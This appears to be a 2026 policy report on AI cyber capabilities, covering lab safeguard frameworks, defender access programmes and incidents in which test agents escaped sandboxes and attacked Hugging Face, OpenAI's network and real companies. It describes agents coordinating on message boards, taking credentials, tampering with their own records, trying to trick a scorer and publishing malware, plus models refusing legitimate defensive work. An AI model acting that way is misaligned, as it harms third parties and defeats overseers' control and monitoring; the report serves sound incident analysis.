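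The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Open-weight models are only months behind, so OpenAI may be able to invoke this clause fairly soon. The last condition stops OpenAI from dropping to the other developer's level, but it requires little if that developer's model has almost no safeguards.

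The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on evidence it could have disputed, and accepted a delay as a result. A framework that existed only for show would probably not have delayed the release. But the delay was short. OpenAI released the model 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical, and published the system card on the day of the release, so outside experts could not comment on the full case beforehand.

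Some outside groups test models before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, did so with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version, with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop dangerous biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so customers might never have noticed that one layer was much weaker than it should have been. The same kind of check could find a missing layer in the cyber safeguards.

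Outside testers need enough time and access for this. SecureBio had the model for 18 days before it delivered its final report. UK AISI completed only some of its tests of whether the first Astra could evade monitoring. It found that Astra could follow instructions about what to put in its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability might help a model hide its intentions. But AISI couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, where hidden intentions would matter most, and it made no claim about whether the monitors would catch them. OpenAI released the model anyway. Its framework provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, but doesn't require OpenAI to delay the release until the testing is finished.

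## Giving defenders access to capable models

A lab that withholds a model from the public can still give access to people who fix software. If attackers will soon have models that find and exploit flaws cheaply, defenders who use such a model first can fix many of those flaws before an attack. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

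The head start helps only if attackers can't get the model, or an equally good one, while defenders are still working, and if defenders find most of the flaws that attackers would later find. The second condition seems likely to hold if both sides use similar models, but a lab can't confirm it in advance. Someone then has to check each flaw, write a fix and get it installed wherever the software runs. Until the fix is installed, finding the flaw doesn't protect anyone, and attackers have good reason to steal any list of unfixed flaws.

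### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got Mythos Preview. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

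Partners would share up to $100 million of free use, then pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any repairs it could disclose.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

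Anthropic published its first results after 45 days, in a post also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic didn't report how many vulnerabilities the partners had fixed in total, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the partners' software had become.

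The records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Its models produce a list of candidate flaws. Outside security firms check some of them, and confirmed flaws go to the maintainers, who look after the program's code. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked candidates too. The May figures for reports and patches below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message by Coopersmith (2026) to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date.

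| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. But the backlog tripled, because Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if the reports stopped, far longer than the head start Anthropic predicted.

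The true backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check, so some are false alarms. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

About five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixes against 26,153 findings, a rate of 0.8%. That rate is misleadingly low because nobody had yet checked most of the findings. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the issues reported to them, excluding reports that Anthropic had withdrawn.

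In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its May results instead of releasing details. Anthropic says it withholds details of unrepaired flaws because they would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that the finding existed when Anthropic said it did, but they can't judge how serious a flaw is until Anthropic reveals it.

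Companies seem to patch their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, who have to handle reports from outsiders. These maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

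In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, given as credits for using Claude. Credits can help a project write patches, but somebody still has to read each patch and decide whether it is safe to release. Anthropic has offered far more in free use of its models than in donations, and paying for more of the maintainers' time would probably do more to shrink the backlog.

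### Access by tier

OpenAI chose to give more people access from the start. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the company was adding tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, with stricter identity checks for more powerful abilities. The programme is now part of Daybreak. Anthropic adopted a similar structure in October, when it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest.

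Penetration testing, which appears in the table, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | No application needed | Reviewing and patching code, planning defences |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, developing exploits for authorised research |
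| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, developing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

For GPT-6 Astra, the difference between OpenAI's tiers is larger than the table suggests. OpenAI says that by the end of November, Blue customers got Astra with its ordinary safeguards unless their organisation also had Red approval. OpenAI's September figures for approved defenders therefore overstate what a lone researcher with Blue approval can get from Astra. That researcher can get reduced refusals only on less capable models, such as GPT-6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red approval.

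Red customers can also use models that OpenAI trains for security work. Axios reported that one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95% of requests for advanced hacking work, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2% for Blue customers, barely more than the 1.5% it answered for everyone else. Red customers need additional approval to use the newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

According to OpenAI, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key to get Blue access. Organisations may have to describe their security work and provide evidence of who they are. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval.

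According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a company applying for Red Team Access for its own testers can submit a recognised security certificate, among other documents. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations must have been a registered business for at least a year, have two testers with professional certificates and provide a recent sample of its work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

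These checks verify a customer's identity, but they can't establish that the customer has permission to attack a particular network or that nobody will misuse the account later. Anthropic therefore keeps most participants' data so that it can look for misuse, and it prohibits some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, in every tier. OpenAI also keeps some safeguards in place after approval.

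Google is one of Glasswing's launch partners and has built its own agent, Big Sleep, for finding vulnerabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy proposal on giving defenders better access to AI, gives Big Sleep as an example of a specialised product built on a general model. A company can share a product like that, or only its results, without giving outsiders unrestricted use of the underlying model.

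### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know that the agent came from an OpenAI test. Its investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted to use AI models to help work out what had happened.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the investigators first sent the log to commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours and said it would usually take days. Later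 that month, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme.

Critics of safeguards quickly cited the case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, as saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly warned that restrictions meant to make people safer might make them less safe. He also complained that Hugging Face could not turn to OpenAI's models for help, but the models Hugging Face later named were Anthropic's.

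In the Hugging Face case, safeguards obstructed legitimate defensive work in an emergency, but the case doesn't show that safeguards burden defenders more than attackers. The intruder was a group of models whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had reduced for a test, not a criminal using a public product, so the case provides no evidence of how much the protections on public products hinder criminals.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It reports that models systematically refused legitimate requests containing words such as "exploit", and were more likely to refuse students who said they were authorised defenders.

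That last result is less perverse than it looks, because such statements are unreliable. The espionage group of 2025, for example, lied to Claude about the purpose of its work. Trusted access verifies identity outside the conversation, with a check that is harder to fake. It should help people like the students more than phrasing their requests better would.

Evidence about attackers is weaker. None of the hacking cases that Anthropic (2026) described in September involved Fable or Mythos. The safeguards on Fable and the restrictions on Mythos may have worked, or attackers may not have needed the stronger models.

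The balance also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 could read attack logs well enough, and anyone could download it, so refusing that work delayed honest investigators without hindering attackers much. Sacks's argument is persuasive for reading logs but less so for building exploits against well-protected software, where Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading closed models that same month.

Vetted access might have spared Hugging Face some of the trouble, but only if it had applied before the intrusion. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, and even a two-day review is slow while an attacker is inside a network. Hugging Face also saw an advantage in running a model on its own computers, because it didn't have to send the log, which contained stolen credentials, outside the company. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers, but says its experience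 is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Selective or open access

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further, telling Forlini that attackers already use agents without restrictions and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same abilities. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company's business depends on open models. His argument is still right about abilities that attackers already have. But openly publishing a model with newer abilities would give them to both sides on the same day, and defenders would lose the time they need for repairs.

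Many security specialists object to restrictions without asking for everything to be open. After the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, executives and researchers at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos argued that this hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Others feared that labs would remove useful abilities to avoid the same treatment. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the security specialist Katie Moussouris said no fix would leave the model equally useful to defenders. Tiered access partly addresses this problem, because a lab can keep an ability for approved users and block it for everyone else.

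*Asymmetry by Design* sets out three levels of openness: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Defenders usually need more experience to get access to more capable models. This makes misuse less likely, but it favours organisations that already have good security. A small hospital with one overworked technician, for example, may be the least likely to qualify even if it needs the most help.

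One remedy is to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't instruct the model to write an exploit. OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build its models into their security products and services. A small company can buy these without passing OpenAI's checks itself, but only from a supplier that OpenAI has chosen. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest, as well as a safety one, in deciding who gets access.

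Small open-source projects can apply to both companies, but a maintainer who applies as an individual can apply only for the lower tiers. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because most maintainers need to confirm and repair flaws, which Anthropic's Defense Access covers, and many lack time more than access.

Defenders in poorer countries face further obstacles. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic says it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It also reviews each new application for the top tier with the US government. A power company's application could therefore fail because of where the company operates, however good its security is.

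Supporters of selective access can reply that repairs to shared software help people everywhere. A fix to Firefox protects a user in Malawi as well as one in California, provided both install it. But a national tax office or a regional bank may depend on software that nobody else uses, and Glasswing's partners have no reason to search it for flaws. In June, when Glasswing was expanding to about 200 partners, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

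## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their sandboxes and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first statement, OpenAI called the internal model a "pre-release model", which made it sound like a future product. A week later, OpenAI said the model was a prototype that the company had never meant to release.

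The fullest accounts all came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), described how the agents had worked together and why they had attacked.

### The warnings before the attack

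The trouble began two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and guessed that another agent might have it. It left a note where other agents could read it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Over the following days, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI, which had meant most of these agents to work alone, calls the result a message board.

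By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the company had not allowed.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to an internal service that many test runs shared. A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity the next day. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were communicating, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

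The agents carried on for another week. On 4 July, they used the service so heavily that it stopped working, which led to a second alert. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and built a fresh copy of the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

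According to OpenAI, the people leading the response in early July did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had seen it again in June. Anyone who knew about all of these events would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another way out and tell one another when they found it, and blocking one flaw did little to prevent this.

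OpenAI now accepts that it missed chances to act. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The stronger wording seems right, at least for the June alert, when staff could see the relevant run and let it continue.

### From the test to Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which could keep working for days. By the early hours of 8 July, agents had regained internet access through flaws that OpenAI had not known about. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas, which started the main message board. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages.

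Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used this board up to 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of agents collaborating in the thousands, which is too high for this board. Most of the agents OpenAI launched in these runs never joined the board.

The agents on the board divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Agents set up mailboxes, asked each other to wait while they finished something, and announced plans so that others could veto them. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest.

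The agents often failed to coordinate. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One invited the others to veto a risky plan, gave them about 40 seconds to reply, and went ahead when none replied. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Testing one agent at a time would miss this extra ability.

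On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users already exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain private information. By that afternoon, they were running their own commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several connected groups of machines.

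About 700 agents took part in the attack. In a separate analysis of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% quickly joined in.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it did not stop the agents deliberately. The attack might have gone much further if the coordinators had kept running.

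The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model the agents ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, still unaware that the intruder was one of its own models, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

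OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack because agents were also attacking its own systems. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, and the investigation led to files that agents had stored on an outside service, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its records of the attack. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

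The table shows how OpenAI responded to each event, apart from the attack itself, which only Hugging Face noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Those leading the July response remain unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
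| 4 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage | On 5 July OpenAI opens a security incident, then rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations restart | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the agents and shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The next day OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags activity in OpenAI's research network | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs |
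| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | It informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | – |

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came nearly eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone after 13 July, Hugging Face might well have used the traces in its own records to identify OpenAI as the source before OpenAI did. OpenAI's statement of 21 July said that its security team discovered the activity "internally". The alert was internal, but it concerned the attack on OpenAI, not the one on Hugging Face.

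The response on 19 July was also slow, given how fast the agents worked. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and the first shutdowns at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained control of one of the underlying machines.

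None of the agents warned a person. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered reporting what was happening, and found between three and six. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anybody.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitor would catch something unfamiliar.

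In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that a similar delay could be far more serious if agents got into a bank or a hospital. Hugging Face's security team caught the intruders within days, but a smaller organisation might have had to wait for OpenAI to notice.

### What the agents damaged

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process data on Hugging Face's platform and gained full control of at least one production machine. They copied four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

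Some of the data belonged to Hugging Face's users. Agents downloaded a private file from one user's account and copied parts of some private datasets into public areas of the site. They encrypted at least one of these copies, but an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol put a small number of private rows into a public dataset.

Agents also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software. Nobody accepted the change, and it never reached a release.

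By late July, OpenAI had found that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. In two of these accounts, the agents had only read information. Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to launch parts of the attack. Modal says that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI found a few more accounts that agents had used during other evaluations, but nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

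Inside OpenAI, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of connected computers that ran the machines used for tests. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Part of this attack came from a second internal model, which belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training. Its agents got back into a system using material that earlier agents had left behind. Switching off the model that led the first attack would therefore not have been enough unless OpenAI had also removed what that model left behind.

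OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data, so the most serious known harm outside the company was to Hugging Face and its users. That harm was much smaller than the agents' access would have allowed. One agent held a key that could have restarted or deleted some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided that doing so would be unethical, but it kept using other stolen credentials.

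OpenAI and one of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, both call the incident a "warning shot". The description fits because the agents had reached systems where they could have done far more damage. They did less mostly because they were narrowly focused on the test, and an attacker directing similar agents would have other aims.

### The outside investigation

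OpenAI was under pressure to explain the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report, then brought in METR, which developed the time-horizon method, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour.

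Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They originally planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. The extra visits made a large difference. After the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check showed that these covered only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack.

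On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. This brought the total to about 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators also had the board's messages and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The published findings are therefore much better supported than they would have been after the planned two days.

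OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the training runs in May, the decision to let the June run continue, or the attack on OpenAI's own network that led to the alert on 19 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

Outsiders know more about what the agents did than about what the company did. The account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI. It is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but no independent party has confirmed that it is complete.

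### What the agents were after

In July, OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. This was the accepted explanation until Wijk and colleagues investigated and found that the agents had largely solved that problem before the attack began. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without completing it, within four hours according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

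The agents didn't think the flag alone would be enough. Some had read online that ExploitGym checks whether an agent used the assigned flaw, and many believed their tasks were impossible to complete that way. They therefore wanted to trick the scorer into accepting their flags, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how it worked.

The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone. OpenAI said the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

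To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 that did so during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
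| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the two reasons were hard to separate, because an agent might want old records to study the scorer. The figures are good evidence that the scorer mattered to nearly all the agents, but weaker evidence that it mattered more than the answers did.

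OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, although its summary also mentions their reasoning about the scorer. The agents had a working answer early on and continued because they mistakenly believed a check was in place. Testers may therefore need to do more than hide the answers better.

Forlini criticises OpenAI for not publishing the prompt it gave the agents. The investigators do describe some of its instructions, which required each agent to use only the assigned flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. The agents' reasoning also identified Hugging Face as off limits. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Unclear wording therefore doesn't seem to explain the attack, though outsiders would need the full prompt to judge for themselves.

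### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment, but the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They needed it because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. They had AI agents do most of the analysis and checked selected passages themselves.

Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was studying and could make that agent's behaviour look more innocent than it was. In one case, it overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but could not rule it out. They also could not question the internal model that had led the attack,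 because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

Some agents had tampered with small parts of the records of their own actions, so the investigators could not be certain that every transcript was accurate.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report to the company. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers cannot check this, but a false statement would be risky because OpenAI's staff and the investigators all know what the earlier drafts contained.

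One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that nobody should regard the report as "truly independent". The reader reasoned that METR and Redwood will get access to future incidents only if OpenAI remains willing, so OpenAI gets good publicity without facing real scrutiny. The reader praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions.

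The investigators' own account partly supports this criticism. They write that they knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions.

The investigators seem to have reached their own view on the questions they were allowed to ask. They contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, pressed for more data when the first set was too narrow, and published the weaknesses of their methods. The commenter's criticism is much stronger on the choice of questions, because OpenAI chose the dates and the agreed scope left out OpenAI's own conduct.

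On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described a broader kind of investigation. This would also have examined whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has partly answered the first and third questions itself. Outsiders could check those answers only if OpenAI gave them access to its training records as well as a week of test runs, and no rule required it to provide either.

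## Incidents where test agents already had internet access

OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandboxes before they could attack Hugging Face. In the other incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, the agents already had a route to the internet. This was a mistake at Irregular and at Frontier Security, another firm that tests models, but UK AISI had allowed it on purpose. An agent with an open connection can leave the exercise just by finding a real system and treating it as a target, without needing a zero-day.

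The distinction is not perfectly clear. In two of the cases at Irregular, the agent made some effort to get online, going through the machines it was supposed to attack. But those machines should not have been connected to the internet, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape in the incidents it reported in July.

### Anthropic's search of its past runs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its old cyber evaluations for similar incidents. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, and all six used Irregular's test environment. Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach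 had not noticed the intrusions.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026. It was in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed and that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, so the total is now four incidents in seven runs. This is fairly reassuring, but AI reviewers can miss incidents. Anthropic found that another of its Claude-based monitors would probably have missed the worst of the four, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

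The prompts for all seven runs stated that Claude had no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

### What each Claude model did

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the runs, all on the same task, which was to find a piece of information inside a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the information. It then discovered a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead, downloading users' email addresses and deleting a user's account. Across the four runs, the agents took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

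Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the name matched. Anthropic later replayed parts of the transcript with changes to see what would have stopped the model. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. When the site carried a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut the share to zero.

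Claude Mythos 5 affected more organisations. It published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python components, expecting its fictional target to install it. PyPI removed the software within an hour, but 15 real systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely check new software. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database.

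The agent spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point tried to get money to pay for a phone number. A human contestant would probably have realised much earlier that this was no longer part of a game. The agent did consider that possibility early in the run, writing that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the date was 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment.

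Anthropic showed the results of the agent's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 to find out how misleading the evidence had been. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly read the evidence that way after only 1% of its actions. In replays, hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but not what it did. The model abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated version to attack in 22% of the replays.

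The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic rates as about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the agent had finished the task. The agent searched for the missing target, tested whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

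In July, Anthropic found this encouraging because only the newest of the three models had stopped. The September assessment makes it much less encouraging. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic can't tell how often.

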